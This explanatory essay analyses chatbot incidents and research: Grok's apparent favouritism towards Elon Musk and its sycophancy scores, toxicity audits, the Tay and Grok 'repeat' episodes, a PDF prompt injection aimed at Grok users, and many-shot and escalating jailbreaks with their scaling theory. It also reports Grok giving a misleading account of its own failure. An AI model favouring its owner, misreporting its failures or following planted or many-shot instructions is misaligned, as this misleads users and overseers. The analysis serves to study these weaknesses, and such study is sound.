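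Cracked also describes a user who posted a photo of Musk in swimming trunks beside one of Michelangelo's *David* and asked which better showed the ideal masculine form. Grok chose the statue. When the user asked again and added that the person on the left was Elon Musk, Grok chose Musk. This is the most striking of the three pairs because the images and the question stayed the same. But naming Musk also implied that his identity should matter. Repeating the test with another famous name would have shown whether Grok was responding to that implication or to Musk.

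Each of the three tests has only one reply per version, which is too few to rule out chance. If Grok had no preference and agreed with any such claim half the time, one pair in four would still show it agreeing with the claim about Musk and disagreeing with the one about Gates. If 20 people tried the swap, about five would get that result and have a screenshot worth posting, and the other 15 would probably post nothing. Fifty replies to each version would make chance easy to rule out. For example, 45 agreements for Musk and 25 for Gates would differ by nearly five standard errors.

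Running the same test on another company's model would help account for who really made each claim. Suppose Grok agreed with a claim 80% of the time when it was attributed to Musk and 30% when it was attributed to Gates, while the other model agreed 45% and 35% of the time. The other model's 10-point gap would reflect whatever makes the claim more believable coming from Musk. The remaining 40 points of Grok's 50-point gap would be specific to Grok.

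Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, used this kind of comparison on a related question. They asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, and had judge models score how favourable each reply was. They then estimated how much more favourable each company's models were towards that company, adjusting for how favourable each model was in general and how negative each story was. A score of 1 would mean complete favour towards the model's own company and none towards the rest. xAI's models scored 0.148, the highest of the seven. DeepSeek's scored 0.082, Anthropic's 0.047 and OpenAI's 0.036, while the models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no clear effect.

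The study did not include Grok 4.1, which xAI had released just before the November episode, and it accessed the models through an API, not on X. It also measured how models handle bad news about a company rather than how they compare its owner with athletes. Its results make a general bias towards xAI plausible but can't explain why extravagant praise appeared so suddenly.

*Value Leakage* (2026) tested other companies' models by swapping company names in questions about AI. For a question about whether an AI bubble would burst, it reports 3,000 replies per model with the model's own company named in the prompt and 15,000 with other companies named. Across this and a second question, Claude models favoured Anthropic, GPT models were neutral and Gemini models leaned against Google. Finke and Casper, however, found a small bias in GPT, which suggests that no single question can establish whether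 a model is partial.

### Where the preference could have come from

xAI did not tell Grok to praise Musk in the instructions it published. TechCrunch found no mention of Musk's name in Grok 4's public system prompt. The Verge, which may have been looking at a different prompt, found a recently added instruction that named him, but it only told Grok not to base replies on his stated beliefs. Following that instruction would have made Grok less inclined to side with him. Many months later, xAI's page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, still showed that these prompts were last updated on 18 November 2025. If the company stopped the praise by editing the instructions, it did not publish the edit there.

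The Verge's reporter also asked the private chatbot to compare the two men, and it said that James had "a significantly better physique". As in July, this suggests a cause specific to the public account. But this is only one reply, and physique is narrower than fitness, so the wording may account for some of the difference.

Engadget noted that the praise had begun within days of the release of Grok 4.1. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) lists sycophancy among the "concerning propensities" it measures. According to Gizmodo's *They Updated Grok. It's Very Eager to Please*, the sycophancy score, for which lower is better, had risen from 0.07 for the previous model to 0.19 or 0.23, depending on the version. But sycophancy alone would not explain the praise, because a model that was merely sycophantic would have agreed with Gates's supposed opinions as readily as with Musk's. The timing does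 not clearly implicate the new model either, because xAI had been sending part of X's traffic to early builds of Grok 4.1 since 1 November. If the new model was responsible, some users should have seen the praise earlier, unless the early builds behaved differently or nobody asked them similar questions.

A model can favour its owner without being instructed to. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that telling a model it was a different company's model switched its preference to that company. This also shifted its preferences among chief executives, although better-known ones had an advantage throughout. Telling Grok that it is Grok, made by xAI, might therefore help Musk in a comparison. The private chatbot can presumably identify itself too, so this can't be the whole explanation.

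On this evidence, users chose the subjects and often restricted the possible answers, but they did not cause Grok's tendency to put Musk first. That tendency could have come from training, unpublished instructions or the posts Grok retrieved. Cracked stated as fact that xAI had briefly retrained Grok to praise Musk, but gave no evidence.

### What ordinary prompts do

For *@GROKSET*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected 1,098,394 posts from 182,707 public threads involving Grok between March and early October 2025, a much broader sample than the viral screenshots. They ran Detoxify, a program that scores text for toxicity, on Grok's replies, and it flagged 366, or 0.09%, which implies roughly 400,000 replies in total. The collection ends before the November episode, and a toxicity classifier would not have flagged most of the flattery anyway.

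Three annotators then read all 366 flagged replies. They found that Grok was rarely toxic without prompting, and that two patterns were common. One was the persona request, in which a user tells the model to speak as a particular character. In one thread, Grok complied when a user asked it to translate a message of sympathy about floods in Nepal in the voice of the rapper Snoop Dogg, with added swear words. The other pattern was tone mirroring, which xAI had explicitly asked for in an old instruction to reflect the tone of a post. After a user swore at Grok and used a slur, Grok gave a correct but profanity-filled explanation of why a dead animal's feet move in boiling water.

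Neither reply is very alarming. Detoxify classed 150 of the flagged replies as obscene, 117 as generally toxic, 63 as insulting and 36 as sexually explicit. Some of the obscene replies contained swearing that users had asked for. The 0.09% is therefore the rate of replies that Detoxify flagged, and the rate of replies that would embarrass xAI could be higher or lower.

The annotators' finding also doesn't show how risky a persona request is, because they looked at what came before toxic replies and didn't count the persona requests that produced harmless ones. If, for example, 70% of the flagged replies followed persona requests and such requests made up 10% of all prompts, each would be about 21 times as likely to get a toxic reply as any other prompt. If they made up 1%, each would be about 230 times as likely. Bobek and colleagues did not count persona requests separately, but they classed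 9.9% of prompts as humour, which includes requests for jokes and roasts, and only 0.4% as harassment. More than half were requests for information or verification. With that mixture, Grok could have a low overall rate of toxic replies and still produce them quite readily for the few users who wanted them.

Personas were a known weakness by November 2025. In a 2023 paper cited by Migliarini and colleagues, Deshpande and colleagues assigned personas to ChatGPT and studied the toxicity of its output.

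An earlier study, *Why So Toxic?* (Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues, 2022), did count the harmless replies. It used a million posts from the politics board of 4chan, a forum known for abuse, as prompts for two small chatbots, and scored each prompt and reply with Google's Perspective API, another toxicity classifier. For the smaller bot, BlenderBot, 5.21% of all exchanges paired a non-toxic prompt with a toxic reply, compared with 3.17% in which both were toxic. The first figure is higher only because there were far more non-toxic prompts. As a share of each type, about 7% of the non-toxic prompts and 11% of the toxic ones got a toxic reply. For the other bot, trained on Twitter conversations, the figures are about 4% and 15%.

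Hostile prompts were thus riskier for both bots, although harmless-looking ones led to many of the harmful replies. Many of these harmless-looking prompts were questions, often about race, gender or politics. Some may have looked harmless only to the classifier, which scored each post on its own and could miss a loaded premise in polite language. These bots were much cruder than Grok, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The paper is useful here mainly because it shows why the denominator matters.

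### The missing antisemitic posts

Migliarini and colleagues report no identity attacks (attacks on people for belonging to a group, such as a religion or ethnicity), even though their collection covers 8 July 2025, the day of Grok's worst antisemitic posts.

Deleted posts are probably a large part of the explanation. The fact-checking site PolitiFact reported that Grok's account announced on the evening of 8 July that xAI was removing the inappropriate posts. The researchers found threads by searching for Grok's replies and then working back to the posts above them, so they would have missed any thread whose only Grok reply had been deleted. They acknowledge this problem and call their toxicity rate a conservative lower bound.

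The researchers also collected fewer conversations in July and early August, cutting their sample from up to 300 per six-hour block to about 150 while they adjusted their software. The bad replies lasted a little over 16 hours, so the sample would contain only about 400 conversations from that period. If one conversation in 1,000 had contained an identity attack, a sample of that size would have missed them all about two times in three. At the normal rate of 300 per block, it would still have missed them all nearly half the time. If one conversation in 100 had contained an attack, the smaller sample would almost certainly have included some, unless xAI had already deleted them.

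The classifier could have hidden other antisemitic replies. Detoxify flagged a reply only if its general toxicity score was above 0.9. The researchers' software then checked specific categories in a fixed order, with identity attack last, and assigned the first that fitted. An antisemitic reply that also contained swearing or an insult would therefore have gone into one of those categories. However, the annotators read every flagged reply and would probably have mentioned a group of antisemitic ones. Replies that never reached 0.9 are a greater concern because nobody reviewed them. Much of what Grok wrote in July was insinuation in fairly clean language, and a reply can name Hitler as the best man for a job without using rude words.

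The researchers' data could help distinguish between these explanations. They recorded how many posts were missing from each thread, and an unusually high number on 8 July would suggest that posts had been deleted. Someone could also read the few hundred surviving threads from that day to see what the classifier had let through.

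## Getting a chatbot to repeat supplied text: Tay in 2016 and Grok in August 2026

The simplest way to make a chatbot say a phrase is to write it and ask the chatbot to repeat it. X users did this to Grok in August 2026 with sentences from their own profiles. Twitter users had done much the same in 2016 to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot from before the era of large language models.

### Tay's "repeat after me"

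Microsoft launched Tay on 23 March 2016 on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. Microsoft designed the chatbot to talk like a 19-year-old American and said it would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets before going offline just after midnight. One called for genocide and contained two ethnic slurs, according to The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016).

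Many of Tay's worst posts were copies of text that users supplied. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) explained that Tay repeated what users wrote if they told it to "repeat after me", so anybody could write a tweet for its account to publish.

Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, traced the discovery of this function on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). He dates the first thread about Tay on 4chan's politics board to 11:00 on launch day. For almost six hours, the board's users baited Tay more or less at random, which got them some laughs but, in his view, did not corrupt it. At about 16:50 somebody stumbled on the function, and five minutes later another user posted instructions on the board. The sequence suggests that the function did more damage than ordinary trolling, though nobody seems to have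 counted how many of the tweets it produced.

Thomas also noticed that some pictures in the press seemed to come from the trolls' own social media posts, not from the original Twitter threads. Such a picture can leave out the command, making the copied sentence look like Tay's own remark.

### Posts that nobody dictated

Tay produced some offensive posts without the repeat function. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, it answered with a nonsensical sentence linking him to Hitler. When another asked whether the Holocaust had happened, it said no. The Verge found that within 15 hours Tay had both called feminism a "cancer" and said it loved feminism.

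Thomas at first believed that Tay added dictated text to its vocabulary and used it in later conversations, but he withdrew this claim after searching for examples and finding none. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, Tay did absorb the trolls' language and repeat it unprompted. The article's example is the Gervais answer, which is weak evidence because a program that builds sentences from a large body of text could connect atheism, totalitarianism and Hitler without learning to do so from trolls. Better evidence would be a sentence that one user dictated and Tay later used with someone else.

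Some chatbots do learn abuse this way. Thomas quotes a developer whose bot became "casually racist" a day or two after he switched it on. He used his logs to trace the change to one very hostile user. Microsoft presumably had similar logs for Tay but did not publish an analysis of them.

On 24 March Microsoft said that some of Tay's replies reflected "the types of interactions some people are having with it". The same day, a spokesperson said that users had coordinated to abuse Tay's "commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. On 25 March Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He blamed a vulnerability that the company had missed through a "critical oversight" but, as The Washington Post pointed out, he did not identify it.

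Thomas suspected that engineers had left Tay's repeat function in by mistake. He later argued that it came from the rules of ALICE, an open-source chatbot library, or something similar. If so, Tay copied text because a programmer had written a rule for copying, and Microsoft could have stopped it by deleting the rule. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* overstates the case by crediting Thomas with proving this, since he had no access to Tay's code.

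### Grok and the profile text

On 11 August 2026, Grok's public account on X posted inflammatory messages about Elon Musk, including a false criminal accusation against him and a call for violence. IBTimes UK reported that users had apparently got Grok to post them by asking it to repeat text from their profiles. The users seem to have written the offensive sentences in full, whereas in July 2025 Grok had added insults and stereotypes that users had not written.

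xAI seems not to have explained the incident publicly or announced a fix. Journalists reported Grok's own explanation instead. According to the Ukrainian site InternetUA, which summarised an article in Futurism, Grok blamed prompt injection and described the accusation as a system error with no evidence behind it. Four days later, the headline of IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) turned this explanation into news.

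Grok was right that the accusation was baseless, but its explanation that this was a prompt injection fits the reported facts poorly. A prompt injection plants an instruction, but here the user apparently gave the instruction openly by asking Grok to repeat a profile, and the profile only supplied the words. The term "injection" suggests a technical break-in, when Grok may simply have done what the user asked.

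A chatbot's account of its own failure is weak evidence even when it is correct. As in July 2025, Grok could only write a plausible explanation from its context, and "prompt injection" is a likely phrase in a discussion of a chatbot that has posted something strange. NPR reports that in July 2025 Grok called its use of the name MechaHitler "pure satire". None of its explanations at the time named the three old instructions that xAI later identified as the cause through its own tests.

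Readers can also mistake posts from a chatbot's account for statements by its developer. Later in August 2026, some people using Grok's website got replies that were pure gibberish. *Grok продовжує надсилати користувачам нісенітниці* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the Grok account on X called this a rare, temporary glitch, and that xAI did not answer TechCrunch's request for comment. Two days after the Grok account's post, Begeek's *Grok déraille chez certains utilisateurs et génère du charabia* (2026) reported that xAI was describing the bug as rare and temporary. If Begeek relied on the Grok account's post, it attributed a language model's guess to the company.

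xAI could answer much of the question about the August posts by checking its logs, which should show the exact context for each post. It could also test how often Grok repeats the same sentence when it appears in a profile, in an ordinary post and in the request itself.

### A user's words among the developer's

Grok's system prompt had included profile details since at least December 2024, when the security researcher Johann Rehberger published three lines from it in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*. The lines, which xAI had added while he was testing the chatbot, gave the user's country, name and X handle. X users choose their own display names and handles, so a few words written by the user appeared among the developer's instructions in the system prompt, which models learn to give high priority.

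Rehberger showed that an attacker could use these details to target specific users. He made a PDF about Albert Einstein that also contained instructions for certain readers. Most people who asked Grok to summarise it would learn, correctly, that Einstein was born in Ulm. When Rehberger asked, Grok said that Einstein was born in Seattle and had claimed that the Earth was flat. Grok did not follow the PDF's other instructions, which were for users in Canada and for Elon Musk, so it was evidently matching the PDF's conditions against the details in its system prompt.

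The attack was in the PDF, and the profile fields only determined whom it targeted. Rehberger did not report putting a slogan or an instruction in his display name, or mention the longer biographies that X users can write. His finding shows that xAI had mixed users' text with its own early on, but not how the profile text reached Grok in August 2026. xAI might have placed it in the system prompt, or Grok's software might have fetched it when a user asked.

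xAI closed all of Rehberger's reports as "Informational", meaning that it did not treat them as vulnerabilities to fix. Keeping users' text out of the system prompt, or marking it clearly as untrusted data, would make Grok less likely to obey an order hidden in a name. It would do less about the August posts, because a model can treat a profile purely as data and still read it out when the user asks.

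### How a language model copies

Microsoft could have deleted a copying rule from Tay, but a large language model has no such rule. It learns to copy during training and uses the same ability for many of its ordinary tasks.

The networks behind modern chatbots contain components called attention heads. At each position in the text, a head weights the earlier tokens and passes on information from those with the most weight. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, examines heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the context, called induction heads. Suppose the rare surname "Quillfeather" appears early in a conversation and the model splits it into the tokens "Quill" and "feather". A head in an earlier layer marks each token with the one before it, so "feather" carries the information that it followed "Quill". When "Quill" appears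 again, an induction head in a later layer uses that mark to find "feather" and raises its score as the next token. The model can therefore complete the name even if the name was not in its training data.

To identify these heads, the researchers used sequences of 25 random tokens, repeated four times. Knowledge of language doesn't help a model predict random tokens, but from the second repetition onwards the model can predict them by copying. They measured how much weight each head gave to the token that had come next in the earlier repetitions.

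"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" examined 34 models at different stages of training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed in a short period after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training text, and the models became much better at using context during the same period. By the end of it, their average error was about 0.4 natural-log units lower on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th, so they typically gave the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability when they had the longer context. Disabling the heads in small, simplified models removed much of this benefit. For larger models, the evidence was mostly that the two changes happened together.

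Copying can make a very improbable sentence likely. Unlike a familiar phrase, a sentence from a stranger's profile may stay improbable at every token. Suppose it has 12 tokens, and each would ordinarily have a probability of 0.1 given the ones before it. The whole sentence then has a probability of one in a trillion. If the sentence is in the context and copying raises each token's probability to 0.99, the whole sentence's probability rises to about 0.89.

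An induction head needs something to match, so it cannot explain why a reply starts copying. The reply starts copying because the user asks the model to repeat the profile, and training rewards models for following requests. Refusal training is also most likely to work at the start of the reply, by making a different opening more likely. But the request is harmless in itself, and the objectionable words are elsewhere in the context. To avoid repeating them, the model has to connect the two before its first token or break off a sentence it is already copying.

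A model also becomes more likely to repeat a sentence the more often that sentence already appears in its context. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Learning to Break the Loop* by building artificial contexts that repeated one sentence and measuring how likely a model was to produce it again. The effect was usually stronger for sentences that were more likely to begin with. The models had not learned this from highly repetitive writing, since only 0.02% of sentences in Wikitext-103, the collection of Wikipedia articles that the researchers used, repeated the one before.

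If several users in one X thread ask Grok for the same sentence, each copy that enters Grok's context could therefore make it more likely to write the sentence again. It's unclear from the reports whether this happened in August. The experiment used older models trained only to predict text, and a chatbot trained to answer requests may respond to repetition differently.

### Repeating and asserting

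When a chatbot repeats a sentence on request, that is very weak evidence of what it would otherwise say. If Grok repeats nearly every sentence users supply, its repetition of an accusation against Musk is no sign that it tends to accuse him. The posts of July 2025, in which Grok chose Hitler's name and added its own insults, are much better evidence of a harmful tendency. Repetition is also useful, because people ask chatbots to proofread, translate and transcribe text they do not agree with, and a journalist may need a chatbot to quote a hateful post to discuss it. On this view, the August posts exposed a badly designed product, and it is inaccurate to call them a rant by Grok.

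The other answer focuses on the people the words are about. Zoë Quinn, a frequent target of the Gamergate online harassment campaign, found that another user had prompted Tay to tweet an insult at her. It made little difference to her that somebody else had supplied the idea. She told designers to ask "how could this be used to hurt someone". Similarly, under defamation law, a person who repeats a libel can generally be liable for it even if somebody else said it first. A call for violence can also reach someone willing to act on it, whoever wrote it.

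In a private chat, the first answer seems right in most cases, because the only reader is the person who supplied the sentence and knows where it came from. A public post shows strangers the sentence under the chatbot's name, and they may see only a screenshot. The profile trick makes the source especially easy to miss. A reader who found Tay's original thread could see the command, but a request to repeat a profile need not contain any of the offensive words. If the user later rewrites the profile, even the full thread no longer shows where Grok got those words.

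Quotation marks and an attribution to the user would help readers see who was speaking, but they would do little for someone falsely accused and would not make a call for violence safe to publish. A developer whose chatbot posts publicly therefore has reason to treat some repetitions as seriously as assertions, even though repetitions reveal much less about the model.

Measurements also depend on whether the judge sees the user's request. A judge that sees it may classify a repeated sentence as a harmless quotation, while one that sees only the finished post will probably count it as objectionable. Including the request helps the judge assess the model's tendencies, while leaving it out better matches what someone scrolling through X would see.

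## Filling the context with examples

A user can bring out unwanted behaviour without writing the unwanted reply. If a conversation already contains fifty rude answers from the chatbot, it will probably answer the next question rudely too, even though the words of that answer appear nowhere in the context. Users who had Grok repeat their profiles relied on it to copy exact text, whereas examples lead a chatbot to imitate a manner of answering. The examples can also be made up, because programmers who use a model through a developer interface, or API, can often send it a whole conversation, including replies the model never gave.

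### Many-shot jailbreaking

During 2023, the longest context a language model could accept grew from about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, to as many as 10 million. Researchers already knew that a few invented exchanges in a prompt could sometimes jailbreak a model. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) put hundreds of these exchanges in a single prompt in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, a project based at Anthropic.

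The researchers had a model without harmlessness training write question-and-answer pairs in which the assistant complied with requests it should have refused. They shuffled the pairs, formatted them as a conversation between a user and the model under test, and put the real question at the end. The ordinary ChatGPT and Claude websites did not let users insert an invented conversation history, so the basic method needed API access.

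The tests covered requests for help with things like weapons and disinformation, yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, and harmless questions that the assistant in the examples answered with insults. On Claude 2.0, five examples had no effect on the harmful requests, while 256 consistently produced harmful answers. About 128 examples were enough to make all five models tested adopt the bad personality traits. The models were Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, all now long out of date. Claude 2.0's rate of harmful answers was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens.

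Examples on other subjects than the final question's worked only if they were varied. When the final question asked for help with deception, examples only about discrimination failed, but examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception. This suggests that the varied examples conveyed something general, such as "this assistant answers everything", that the narrow set did not.

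### The power law

Anil and colleagues found that the unwanted reply became more likely in a regular way as they added examples:

−E[log P] = C × n^(−α) + K

P is the probability of the unwanted reply, n is the number of examples, and E means an average over many questions. The left-hand side is a negative log-probability, so it falls as the reply becomes more likely. C sets the starting level, α sets how fast the examples take effect, and K is a floor that the left-hand side approaches.

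With invented values of 10 for C, 0.5 for α and zero for K, every fourfold increase in examples halves the negative log-probability. The typical probability of a bad reply is then about 1 in 22,000 after one example, 0.7% after four, 8% after 16, 29% after 64 and 54% after 256. Someone who sampled 100 replies would almost certainly see no bad ones after one example, and would have an even chance of seeing none after four. The negative log-probability would already have halved by then, which is why the researchers measured it instead of just counting bad replies.

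For a yes-or-no question, P is the probability of the behaviour itself, but for insults it is only the probability of particular insulting replies.

Ordinary tasks such as trivia and logic puzzles followed the same kind of power law. The researchers also showed mathematically that simplified induction heads, the copying components described in the previous section, can produce power laws. They suspected that many-shot jailbreaking uses the model's general ability to learn from examples in a prompt. If so, the vulnerability would be hard to remove without making the model worse at useful tasks.

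Safety training raised the starting level but barely changed the exponent. In the invented case, doubling C from 10 to 20 raises the number of examples an attacker needs to reach 29% from 64 to 256, which might be enough protection for a model with a short context. Halving the exponent to 0.25 instead would raise the number to 4,096. The researchers also tried to lower the exponent by training models on many-shot prompts of up to ten examples, but this hardly changed it. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had higher exponents, so they picked up the bad behaviour from fewer examples.

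### Newer models

Later researchers found the same pattern in models from 2024. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the power law on Llama 3.1 8B. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues repeated the personality tests on Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2. The small models adopted the traits within 128 examples, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama needed only a few. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) compared several model architectures and concluded that context length mattered more than the details of the attack.

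Newer models seem to resist jailbreaks in general better than older ones. *JailMeter* (2026) tried 11 methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success rates mostly fell with each release. It also found that small models sometimes look safer than large ones because they can't follow a complicated jailbreak and respond incoherently. None of this shows how many examples it would take to change the behavior of the strongest models of late 2026, since the replications used much weaker ones.

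### Examples as evidence

One explanation is that the model uses each example as evidence about who is speaking. Its training text comes from many kinds of writer, including polite assistants and rude people. To predict text well, the model has to infer which kind of writer produced it, and earlier replies help with that. Bayes' rule describes how to combine this evidence.

Suppose that there are two hypotheses: the assistant in this conversation is polite, or it insults people. The odds of the second are its probability divided by the probability of the first. Each example multiplies the odds by the number of times more likely that example is if the assistant is insulting. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

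log-odds after n examples = prior log-odds + n × (evidence per example)

If the insulting assistant starts with a probability of one in a million, its log-odds start at about −13.8. Each example that is about 1.65 times as likely to come from the insulting assistant as from the polite one adds 0.5 to the log-odds. It therefore takes 28 such examples (13.8 ÷ 0.5 = 27.6) to raise the probability above one half.

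The last column of the table shows what happens if the first example is again worth 0.5 but later ones are worth less, so that the total evidence grows with the square root of the number of examples.

| Examples | Chance of the insulting assistant, equal evidence | Chance, shrinking evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 10 | 0.015% | 5 in a million |
| 20 | 2% | 9 in a million |
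| 28 | 55% | 14 in a million |
| 36 | 98% | 20 in a million |
| 256 | almost 100% | 0.3% |
| 764 | almost 100% | 50% |

When each example adds the same amount of evidence, the behaviour seems to change very little over the first 20 examples, then becomes dominant within the next 16. A tester who stopped at ten examples would therefore see little cause for concern.

The measured power law is more gradual than a model in which every example adds equal evidence. In that model, going from 28 examples to 56 would raise the chance from 55% to more than 99.9999%. A power law with an exponent of 0.5 and no floor would raise it only to about 65%. Later examples evidently count for less, perhaps because they resemble earlier ones, so the hundredth insult adds little to the first 99.

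Bigelow and colleagues therefore changed the formula so that total evidence grows as n^(1−α), with α between zero and one. The middle column of the table uses α = 0 and the last uses α = 0.5. The researchers fitted their version to Llama 3.1 8B and used it to predict held-out results. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98, although the held-out results came from the same model and the same personality tests.

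*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) compares a Bayesian formula with power laws and a logistic curve as descriptions of how a model's predictions change as examples are added to the prompt. For small models that the researchers trained on artificial data, the Bayesian formula best predicted the rest of a curve from its first 5%. For seven Llama and Gemma models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, all the formulas fitted about equally well, with the logistic curve slightly ahead. The researchers say their results are compatible with the models doing Bayesian inference but don't establish it.

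Arora and colleagues' comparison of Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction training is more informative. The training lowered the prior probability of unsafe behaviour, but enough examples still brought it back. This agrees with Anil and colleagues' finding that training changed the starting level but did not change the exponent. It may not be true of all training. In experiments on artificial data, Arora and colleagues found that enough further training also damaged a model's knowledge of the behaviour they were suppressing, though larger models needed more training for this to happen.

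*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) favours another account, in which reading examples changes a model's behaviour much as a little extra training on them would, though it also describes the mechanism behind many-shot jailbreaking as unexplained. The two accounts may be compatible, since one describes what the model computes and the other describes how it might compute it.

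### A theorem about long prompts

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* turns the idea of competing speakers into a theorem. It treats the model's distribution over text as a mixture of a badly behaved part, P₋, and a well-behaved part, P₊:

P = w × P₋ + (1 − w) × P₊

Every sentence has a behaviour score from −1, very bad, to +1, very good. The main theorem needs three assumptions. First, the weight w must be greater than zero. Second, the bad part's average score must be no higher than some negative number γ, whatever text comes before. Third, the two parts must remain distinguishable, meaning that each new sentence drawn from the bad part must add, on average, more than some fixed amount β to the evidence for that part, no matter how many sentences from it came before.

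Then for any small number ε there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. Its length in sentences is:

(ln(1/w) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) ÷ β

With w at one in a million, β at 0.5 and ε at 0.1, that is 35 sentences. The worked example needed only 28 because it stopped at even odds, while the theorem requires the bad part to take over almost completely. Because the number of sentences depends on the logarithm of w, making the bad part rarer gives developers little protection. Making it a thousand times rarer adds only 14 sentences to the prompt.

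The proof builds the prompt by drawing sentences from the bad part. Nobody can extract that part from a real model, so the researchers trained a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to be disagreeable and used its sentences instead. About three were enough to make the original model disagreeable, far fewer than the 128 or so examples in the many-shot personality tests. The models and prompts were different, but the gap shows how much the effect of each sentence can vary. The researchers estimated β at between 5 and 20 in their experiments, compared with 0.5 in the worked example.

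They also found that β was about five times higher in the chat model than in the version without safety training. They conjecture from this that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour, which would shorten the prompt needed to bring it out.

### Whether deployed systems meet the assumptions

The short version of the theorem, that a long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour with a non-zero probability, omits the other two assumptions. For example, a model might have a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a slur through an unlucky run of samples in otherwise ordinary text, yet contain no speaker who persistently uses slurs for further examples to bring out.

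The assumption that the probability is above zero is the easiest to accept, because safety training makes harmful replies rarer without ruling them out. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found further signs of this when they tested eight attacks on three downloadable models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that single persuasive messages also worked on recent commercial models, succeeding in 0.42% to 7.63% of attempts, depending on the Claude model.

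The assumption that the bad part stays bad and stays distinguishable is less certain. A developer could train a model to refuse when a prompt contains a long run of harmful examples. Extra examples would then eventually make a harmful reply less likely, and the theorem would not apply. Anil and colleagues tried something like this by training on many-shot prompts. It did not work, but they did not rule out that a different kind of training could. The theorem still holds if the assumption fails in a milder way. An appendix to *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* allows the evidence from each sentence to shrink as a power law, provided that the total still grows without limit. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the same form to real models.

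The required prompt also has to fit in the context, which gave some protection when models accepted 4,000 tokens but gives much less now. A system prompt that encourages good behaviour helps, but according to a further theorem, the length of the misaligning prompt grows only in proportion to that of the system prompt.

The biggest gap between the theorem and a deployed chatbot is that the chatbot can have parts besides the model, such as a filter. The paper does consider a system that generates several replies and delivers the best behaved, but with a long enough prompt, all the candidates are bad and the system still delivers one. A separate filter can block every candidate, and the theorem puts no limit on how well such a filter might work. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that most of its 28 jailbreaks do not get past the classifiers that currently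 protect Claude, though the strongest attackers can.

The theorem is a good reason to doubt that training alone will make an unwanted reply impossible to elicit, but it doesn't prove that someone can get any given reply out of a commercial chatbot.

### Drift over several turns

In an ordinary conversation the user can't write the chatbot's side, but the chatbot's real replies also become examples. If a user starts by demanding a racist statement and the chatbot refuses, for example, the refusal enters the context and makes further refusals more likely. Under the theorem for conversations in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, the user must write extra text to outweigh the chatbot's good replies. With the values measured on Llama 2, this is about one and a half sentences for every sentence from the chatbot, plus smaller terms.

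An attacker can escalate gradually, starting with requests the chatbot has no reason to refuse and making each a little worse than the last. The context then fills with replies in which the chatbot complied, and it contains no refusals that would make the chatbot more likely to refuse the next request. Hostile X threads may have affected Grok in a similar way in July 2025, although other users, not Grok, had written much of the hostile text.

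Conversations can also drift without anyone intending it. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), a 2024 study by Li and colleagues found that Llama 2 70B moved significantly away from its assigned personality within eight rounds of talking to itself.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for such drift in a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. They asked three downloadable models to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. The roles differed mainly in how much they resembled the model's normal helpful character. The researchers subtracted the average for all the roles from the average for the normal character to get a direction they call the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along it measures how close the model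 is to its usual character.

Other models then played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models being tested stayed close to their normal character when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, even though the simulated users were not attempting a jailbreak. In one case study, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged the suicidal thoughts of a simulated user in distress.

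The user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, so the drift was not simply a build-up of evidence. The message explained only about 10% of the variation in how far the reply had moved since the last one. A model that had drifted could apparently return to normal if the user asked for something practical. However, the latest message depends on the conversation so far, and a user who is escalating is unlikely to make such a request.

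Moving away from the normal assistant character made harmful replies more likely. The researchers gave the models a role and an unrelated question, then asked a harmful question. The further the first reply was from the normal character, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The role also mattered, as models playing demons gave more harmful answers than models playing angels, though both roles were about equally far from the assistant.

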